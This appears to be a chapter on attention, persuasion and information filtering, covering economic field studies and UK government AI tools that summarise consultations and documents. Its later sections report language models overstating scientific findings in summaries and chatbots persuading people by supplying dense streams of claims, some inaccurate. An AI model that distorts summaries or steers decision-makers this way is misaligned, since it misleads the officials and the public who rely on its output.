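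Attention was clearly scarce here, because a cheap, effective policy had gone unused in most municipalities until someone spent 45 minutes explaining it. The mayors also chose whether to attend and gave something up to do so. But Hjort and colleagues didn't vary the length of the session or how much a mayor stood to gain, so they couldn't tell whether the mayors who stayed away had weighed the choice well.

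The experiment comes closest to observing a well-meaning adviser, because the organisers wanted to help and chose which of many possible policies the mayors would hear about. They picked one that was cheap, easy to introduce and well supported by research. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that this policy might have displaced another effective one, but they found no change in the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, the only alternative they checked.

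They also can't rule out that a plain recommendation to send reminders would have worked just as well. In Bloedel and Segal's model, an adviser chooses between giving a bare recommendation and giving the details behind it. A version of this experiment could have compared the two. It would also have to include advice that mayors should reject, since recommendations that persuade every mayor may persuade them to adopt bad policies too.

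### Bad news on a Friday

In *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (2009), Stefano DellaVigna and Joshua Pollet compared how share prices responded to earnings announced on Fridays and on other weekdays. For Friday announcements, the immediate response was 15% weaker, the delayed response was 70% stronger, and trading volume was 8% lower. Investors apparently took longer to absorb Friday's news, which would give a company a reason to announce poor results that day.

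The evidence that investors pay less attention on Fridays turned out to be weaker than it looked. In *Are Friday Announcements Special?*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found that companies that announce on Fridays also get a muted response on other days. The muted response may therefore be due to the companies and have little to do with the weekend. Even if investors pay less attention on Fridays, that wouldn't prove that managers choose the day for this reason.

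The evidence of intent is clearer for politicians. US presidents can sign executive orders without a vote in Congress, so they can choose the timing. Djourelova and Durante (2022) found in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* that, over about four decades, presidents were more likely to sign them just before days when other important stories dominated the news. This happened only under divided government, when a hostile Congress was more likely to criticise the order, and only with news that a president could predict. If the timing had been accidental, the same pattern should have appeared with surprise events.

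This is good evidence that informed parties exploit limited attention. It is weaker evidence of how well the tactic works, because voters might have ignored most of these orders on any day. The orders were also public documents, so the presidents withheld nothing. They chose only when people could learn about them, and none of the models of flooding or censorship includes that choice.

A third way to make bad news less conspicuous is to write more about it. Feng Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, found that companies with lower earnings published longer annual reports that were harder to read. The models of obfuscation predict this, and some advisers in Jin and colleagues' experiment similarly chose complicated reports. Complexity served no purpose in that experiment except to obscure bad news, but a company that has had a bad year may need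 more pages to explain what went wrong.

### Measuring voters' attention

To study attention outside a laboratory, economists need to measure it from what people say or do. One method uses professional forecasters. Suppose inflation turns out to be 4%, and along the way forecasters raised their average forecast from 2% to 3%. They closed half the gap, which implies that they gave the new information a weight of one half. If they close a share κ of the gap, then

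remaining error = ((1 − κ)/κ) × latest revision

Here κ is a weight on news, unrelated to the attention cost in the weight-limit example. A small κ means that forecasts move slowly towards the truth.

*Political Rational Inattention* (Goldstein, Lagziel and Raveh, 2025) cites earlier work by Coibion and Gorodnichenko and others, who used this method and found that forecasters pay more attention during recessions. That fits the theory, since economic news is worth more when the economy is in trouble. The students who counted red balls also became more accurate when the reward rose. But forecasters may revise slowly because the news is unreliable, even if they read it closely, and news may be easier to interpret in a recession.

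Goldstein and colleagues adapted the method to American voters, using the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people say before presidential elections who they think will win. They divided the last 77 days before each election into six periods and, for each period, calculated the share of people in each state who expected a Republican victory. They measured attention as the proportion of changes in this share that went towards the eventual winner. If expectations rose and fell at random, this proportion would be about 50%.

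The average state scored 58%. Across elections from 1952 to 2020, the score ranged from 50% to almost 70%, and it tended to be higher after unemployment rose. States that were more attentive to politics by this measure were also more attentive to the economy.

The measure is rather crude. The survey covered about 35,000 people in 17 elections and questioned different people each time. If they had been spread evenly over 50 states and six periods, each average would have come from about seven people, so many of the changes may be chance. A voter who notices that the eventual loser is gaining support also counts as inattentive. Goldstein and colleagues partly address this with a second version, which compares expectations with how people said they would vote.

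### How more attention could divide voters

Goldstein and colleagues built a model in which people who pay more attention to the same facts agree less, even though everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them correctly. Each person listens to one of two advisers. One wants his audience to accept a list of political claims, and the other wants his audience to reject them. Each claim is equally likely to be true or false.

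Following the evidence on a claim takes a fixed effort, so an adviser has to make his reports accurate enough to be worth following. People also have limited attention, which Goldstein and colleagues measure by mutual information. Suppose the fixed effort is a loss of 0.1, on a scale where being right about a claim is worth 1. The table shows two reports the first adviser could offer, each only just worth following.

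| | Balanced report | Slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim when it is true | 60% | 100% |
| Supports the claim when it is false | 40% | 80% |
| Listener's belief in the claim after a supportive report | 60% | 56% |
| Listener's belief in the claim after an unsupportive report | 40% | 0% |
| Attention used, in natural-logarithm units | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| How often the listener is right | 60% | 60% |
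| How often the listener accepts the claim | 50% | 90% |

The adviser prefers the slanted report, but it uses nearly four times as much attention as the balanced one. It rarely goes against the claim, but when it does, it proves the claim false, and such a conclusive message carries a lot of information. He can offer the slanted report if his audience has 0.075 units of attention for each claim, but he has to offer the balanced one if it has only 0.02.

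The other adviser does the same in the opposite direction. The two audiences each side with their own adviser on about 24% of claims when the reports are balanced, and on 80% when they are slanted. Paying more attention hasn't made anyone more accurate, because the advisers have used all the extra attention to win agreement. The listener gets just enough accuracy to make up for her effort, as did the judge who might not open the prosecutor's report.

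The audiences stay fairly close on any one claim. After supportive reports from their own advisers, one gives the claim a probability of 56% and the other 44%. They become polarised because they disagree in the same direction on claim after claim. The result also depends on each person hearing only one side, because people who followed both advisers would all hold the same beliefs.

Goldstein and colleagues used survey answers from 19,646 people between 1980 and 2020 to test the prediction that attention increases polarisation. Each person rated both main parties from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The average gap between the two ratings was 34 points. Where political attention was one standard deviation higher, the gap was about 2 points (6%) wider. The whole increase came from people feeling warmer towards their own party, and their feelings about the other party didn't change significantly.

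This supports the prediction but provides little evidence about the advisers who are supposed to cause the effect. The survey doesn't record what anyone read or who wrote it, and liking a party is different from believing its claims. An exciting campaign could also make people both follow politics and feel more loyal. Goldstein and colleagues controlled for how close people expected the race to be and got a similar result, but other things also make a campaign exciting. They also estimated each state's attention in each election by multiplying the state's average over all elections by the national figure for that year, so their measure would miss a sudden loss of interest in one state.

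### Seeing what an adviser left out

To observe attention management directly, a researcher would have to compare everything an adviser had with what he passed on. Researchers helped the advisers behind the Ethiopian circular and the Brazilian session make their choices. The surveys of voters contain no messages, and a company's annual report doesn't show what its managers chose to omit.

Eisensee and Strömberg came closest, because they had both a database of disasters around the world and an archive of what the television networks had shown. They found that the networks left out about nine disasters in ten and were especially likely to leave out droughts and epidemics. But the networks weren't advising the ambassador and had no evident stake in his decision.

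A researcher could study a ministry in the same way, by comparing everything that reached an adviser's office with the minister's briefings. Omissions alone wouldn't prove that the adviser was steering the minister, since any useful briefing leaves out most of what the adviser has read. A change of adviser would provide better evidence. If the new adviser wanted different decisions and left out different facts, while the same kinds of documents kept arriving, his aims would be a likely explanation.

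## AI systems that filter and summarise for decision-makers

When a computer program filters an official's reading, researchers can compare the original documents with what the official received. British government departments use such programs and have published several evaluations of them. Most of the programs rely on *large language models*, which are trained on large amounts of text and can sort, summarise and write it. The evaluations mainly measure how often the programs' output matches people's judgments and how much time the programs save. They provide little evidence about whether anyone decides differently as a result.

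### Where British officials use AI

Redbox, a UK government AI tool, let civil servants summarise long documents and draft briefing notes. At its peak, 5,330 officials used it, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The Institute for Government notes that it could also summarise the policy recommendations in submissions, the papers that officials send to ministers. The government stopped developing it once technology companies began to include similar tools in software that departments already had. According to Dennen and Chernbumroong's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026), the central team retired its code in December 2025, while the Department for Business and Trade kept its own version, renamed DBT Assist. Apolitical's *DBT Assist* lists quality-checking ministerial submissions among the tool's uses, so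 the tool may examine a submission before the minister sees it.

Consult sorts responses to public consultations by theme. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. The program generates a list of themes for each question, policy officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. Officials can see how often each theme came up and open the original responses. The Independent Water Commission used Consult on more than 50,000 responses to its review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. The Commission's team also read the responses from stakeholders by hand.

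The Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the tool has processed 200,000 responses and estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation.

### How closely the sorting matches people's

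These evaluations use the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If the tool assigns themes A and B to a response and a reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

The largest test is *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult. It covers a consultation on disability benefits in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.82 when compared with a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.71 when compared with each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses.

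This makes Consult look more reliable than the people checking it, but the reviewers saw its answer before giving their own. If two reviewers each changed 27% of Consult's answers, independently and never in the same way, each would agree with Consult 73% of the time but with each other only 53% of the time. Consult would have the higher agreement rate because both reviewers started from its answer, even if it were no better at the task than they are. In the real test, pairs of reviewers gave identical answers 65% of the time, so they probably made some of the same corrections.

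The water review had a similar result, with Consult agreeing with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because Consult could match either group. A third group of people that agreed with each of the other two 55% of the time could match at least one of them in up to 78% of cases.

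When the Department for Transport tested its tool against researchers who had not seen the tool's output, it found 75% of the themes they had found and scored 0.75 for assigning themes to responses. When reviewers started from the tool's output and corrected it, the figures were 90% and 0.93. Part of the gap probably comes from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It is uncertain how much, because the two tests used different questions and the department improved the tool along the way.

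In the blind test, the tool found between 57% and 85% of the researchers' themes, depending on the question. About half the themes it proposed matched none of theirs. Some of these may have been real themes that the researchers missed or thought unimportant, and others may have been inventions. The department didn't separate the two.

A theme that is missing from the list can't be assigned to any response, so the final counts omit it too. The department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which language models both chose the themes and assigned them. The best model scored only 0.45 against people who did both steps.

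### One engineer among five thousand residents

Agreement scores are most informative about common themes. When the Incubator for AI checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. The remaining themes moved by half a place on average, which is reassuring for a minister who wants to know what most respondents talked about.

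Suppose an official uses an AI tool to sort 5,000 responses to a consultation on a bridge by theme, and one response is from a retired engineer who has seen a crack in a pier. If the tool drops her point, the ranking of common themes stays the same and the average F1 score falls by at most 0.0002, so the official could miss the most important fact in the file without noticing any problem with the tool.

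The Department for Transport's tool has a separate step that looks for rare but relevant points, which the department calls "golden insights". In live use, the tool found 90% of the golden insights on the final list. Reviewers could add points it had missed, but they looked for them in a random sample of responses. If three people in 10,000 raise a point, a sample of 200 has about a 6% chance of including it. The 90% figure therefore probably overstates the share of rare points the tool catches.

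Document summaries are harder to score. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers a trial in which the Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff Microsoft's AI assistant and asked them to keep a diary of how they used it. The 300 or so who did reported saving 0.8 hours each time they summarised research, after the department adjusted for summaries that they didn't use or wouldn't otherwise have made. In an observed test, staff with the assistant summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, compared with nearly 42 minutes for staff without it. Their summaries also scored higher for accuracy, but only 11 people took part across all the observed tests.

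In the diaries, 22% of users said they had noticed the assistant presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said they hadn't. Neither figure measures how often the assistant left something out. Someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading a document can't easily tell what the summary leaves out.

### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened claims by changing the past tense to the present, turning findings into recommendations, or dropping limits, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general.

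One study found that two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, some of whom were also taking other medication. A model summarised this as showing that the drug was an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts led to a summary with at least one of these broad claims. Twenty percent of the original abstracts already contained one.

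| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Across the models and abstracts tested, asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they don't test this. They also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

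The study measures wording, and a change of tense may be harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their error rates may not apply to the ones officials use now. But with the same plain request, the rate varied from 31% to 89% depending on the model, and an official who receives a summary may not know which model produced it.

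Peters and Chin-Yee also cite an audit of news summaries in which the share with misrepresentations ranged from 15% for GPT models to 34% for Google's Gemini.

A summary that leaves out a study's limits merges cases that call for different decisions. If an official responsible for bridges reads only that a coating prevents rust, she can't tell whether the trial covered bridges like hers. Bloedel and Segal's well-meaning adviser also merges cases, but he chooses which ones, and the decision-maker knows his rule for doing so. Readers may disagree about what a broad scientific claim means, since *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such claims differently.

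### Persuasion by weight of facts

The best evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000.

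The advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to reply at human speed and length. This fits earlier experiments that Hackenburg and another team published in 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises them as showing that the density of facts in a reply mattered more than tailoring it to the person or using a larger model.

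Some of those facts were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, the models and instructions that persuaded people most also produced less accurate claims. But a chatbot doesn't have to be inaccurate to persuade people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with a persuasive chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and about 96% of its claims passed the test for accuracy.

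Persson's adviser supplies so much irrelevant material that the decision-maker stops reading, whereas these chatbots supply relevant claims and people take in enough of them to change their minds. The experiments don't show whether they do so because they have learned something or because they can't think of replies quickly enough.

Persuading someone in conversation also differs from choosing what she reads. In conversation, she can object or ask for the other side, and she usually knows which view she is hearing. An official reading a ten-page digest has less reason to suspect that anyone is trying to persuade her. But she may have days to decide and colleagues who disagree, whereas the experiments measure the effect of a conversation on its own. We can't infer from their results how much a biased digest would change her decision.

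They do show that a language model can serve an assigned aim by supplying facts. To test whether an aim also changes what the model selects, a researcher could give it the same thousand pages twice and ask for the ten most useful each time. One set of instructions would only describe the official's decision, while the other would add a preference for closing the bridge. Each run can start afresh, so the researcher could repeat the task hundreds of times and attribute any consistent difference to the preference. Giving the two selections to different officials would then show whether that difference changed their decisions.

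### When help increases effort

*Human and Machine* (2024), by Tamer Boyacı, Caner Canyakmaz and Francis de Véricourt, models a situation closer to the official's. A rationally inattentive person receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine, and taking it in requires no attention. She then decides how closely to examine what the machine doesn't cover. In the model, the machine always makes her more accurate overall, but it can increase one type of error. It can also make her work harder, especially when her attention is most limited.

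Suppose a grant application deserves approval only if its costs are sound and its benefits are real. Half of all applications have sound costs, and half of those have real benefits, so 25% deserve approval. A correct decision is worth 1 to the official and a wrong one 0, and each unit of information again reduces her payoff by λ. The tool shows her whether the costs are sound, but she has to judge the benefits herself.

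| | λ = 0.5, no tool | λ = 0.5, with tool | λ = 1, no tool | λ = 1, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88% | 94% | 75% | 87% |
| Applications wrongly approved | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Applications wrongly refused | 9.9% | 3.0% | 25% | 6.7% |
| Average attention used | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 |

Without the tool, the official at λ = 1 refuses every application, because good ones are too rare to be worth looking for. Once the tool has ruled out half of the applications, each remaining one is as likely to be good as bad. She starts reading and finds most of the good ones, but also approves some bad ones. At λ = 0.5, she reads applications even without the tool, so the tool saves her effort. She still approves slightly more bad applications than she would without it, because the ones she examines look more promising.

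An evaluation that counted only correct decisions would favour the tool in both cases. A department that mainly wanted to avoid wasting money on bad projects might not favour it, and staff who expected it to lighten their work could be disappointed.

The example assumes that the machine is never wrong and that its output takes no effort to understand. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) drops the second assumption. In its model, the effort of understanding a tool's output is proportional to how much information it contains about the outcome. The user usually can't redesign the output, so she has to choose among the available tools. If understanding the output took no effort, a tool that reported probabilities would be at least as useful to her as one that had lost information because its makers built preferences into its training. When it does take effort,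 the tool that reports probabilities may be less useful.

### Whether software can commit

A human adviser may be tempted to abandon his rule once he has seen the facts, but a program can apply the same instructions to every file. It could even follow Lipnowski and colleagues' downplaying rule, which requires it to report a fixed share of extreme states as "leave it alone". Some students in the urn experiment couldn't follow the rules that would have paid them best, whereas a random-number generator would have no such difficulty. (A public body that programmed false reports into its briefings would have other difficulties.)

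Several parties share the adviser's role. A company trains the model, a department writes its instructions, and an official runs it and decides what to do with the result. Any of them can change the rule for what is selected. The Department for Transport had to rewrite and retest its instructions whenever it changed models. Officials who moved from Redbox to Microsoft's assistant got a different filter, though they may have thought they were using the same service.

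Language models also produce different outputs when they run twice on the same material. The Department for Transport reduces this variation by running several analyses and combining them. But an adviser who works alone can run a summariser as often as he likes. If each summary has a 30% chance of leaving out an awkward fact, five attempts give him an 83% chance that at least one will omit it. He can forward that one and truthfully say that the computer wrote it. Using a summariser limits his ability to leave facts out only if someone else controls how often he runs it or keeps a record of every attempt.

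### Knowing how the program selects

In the persuasion models, the decision-maker also knows the adviser's rule. Suppose the official thinks the bridge is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Ten independent inspections each report a fault 60% of the time if the bridge is unsound and 40% of the time if it is sound. She receives four of the reports, all of which found a fault. If she thinks they are a random selection, her belief that the bridge is unsound should rise to 84%. If she knows that the program picks four fault reports whenever there are at least four, the same four reports should raise it to only 60%.

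Perhaps nobody can give an official a simple rule for what a language model selects. Consult's developers have published its code, but the selection also depends on a model trained on vast amounts of text. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record from the British science and technology department, explains the tool's purpose and states that it makes no policy decisions. This is useful, but it won't help an official judge what a summary has left out.

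Tests can give a decision-maker a rough idea of the errors a tool makes. In the benefits consultation, reviewers added 19,047 themes to Consult's answers and removed 6,498, so an official could reasonably assume that it misses themes more often than it invents them. But a tool's performance varies with the material. Consult scored 0.76 on an earlier Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, lower than on benefits, and the Department for Transport found large differences between questions within the same test.

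Knowing a system's aim may help people even when they don't know the rule it uses to select information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. The chatbot's claims were mostly accurate, so people apparently discounted true information once they knew why they were getting it. Discounting is the right response to a one-sided selection, but the result doesn't show whether they discounted by the right amount. A label disclosing intent also couldn't warn them about a program that persuades without having been designed to.

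### Effort that moves from reading to checking

A summary saves an official's attention only if checking it takes less attention than reading the original. False statements are fairly easy to catch if the summary gives a source for each claim. Omissions are harder to catch because the missing passage could be anywhere in the original.

Sampling works well for common themes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a theme that 5% of respondents mention, a reviewer needs to read 59 randomly chosen responses. If only one respondent in a thousand mentions it, she needs to read about 3,000. The Department for Transport found that reviewing 100 responses took between one and five hours, so reading 3,000 would take 30 to 150 hours.

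In the Consult evaluation, the median check took 19 seconds. Reviewers made an average of 0.40 changes per response when they took under 5 seconds and 0.72 when they took over a minute. The Incubator for AI concludes that reviewers spent as long as they needed on complex answers. The responses checked fastest were much shorter, which supports this conclusion, but the data can't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

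People may also stop checking as a tool improves. Suppose an error in a summary reduces the official's payoff by 1, and a check that always finds errors takes effort worth 0.05. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, she checks every summary and no errors get through. If it is wrong only 4% of the time, checking is no longer worthwhile, so all the errors get through. Her expected loss falls from 0.05 to 0.04, but people who rely on her decisions face errors in 4% of cases instead of none. Lester and colleagues similarly found that more informative evidence could make a juror less accurate by giving her less reason to study the rest.

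A department could still use the better tool and require checks on the gravest decisions, or assign the checking to someone whose job is to find errors. Glazer and Rubinstein's approach, in which the adviser indicates which claim to check, would help with statements in the summary but not with what it omits.

### Omissions without a motive

In most of the persuasion models, the adviser leaves things out for a reason. The decision-maker can therefore learn from what is missing, for instance by becoming suspicious when an enthusiastic adviser doesn't mention cost. If a program drops the section on cost by accident, its absence is not evidence about the cost. An official who becomes suspicious anyway may turn down a good project.

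Audits are more useful against accidental errors than against deliberate omissions. If an official checks a random tenth of the summaries a program writes for her, she can expect about the same error rate in the rest, at least until someone changes the model or the material. She can also tell the program's operators in advance which summaries she will check, provided none of them has a stake in her decisions. A self-interested adviser who knows which files she will check can put his omissions in the others.

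A model's summaries can consistently favour one decision even if nobody intends them to. For example, a model that repeatedly leaves out the limits of scientific findings makes interventions look more widely effective than the evidence shows. These errors won't balance out over many decisions, as random errors would tend to. If several departments use the same model, a second opinion from another department may repeat the mistake.

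Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The Department for Transport cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues, who found that language models' mistakes in classifying interviews were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed. The department found no such pattern in its own tool. The Incubator for AI likewise found that Consult performed about equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities. Reviewers judged that the list of themes had missed a substantive point in 4.4% of responses from each group.

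People who respond to a consultation may have a stake in the decision, even though the program that summarises their responses does not, and they can exploit an otherwise harmless error if they learn to predict it. For example, if a lobby group discovers that a tool counts repeated short points reliably but overlooks qualifications buried in long letters, it can ask its supporters to send short points.
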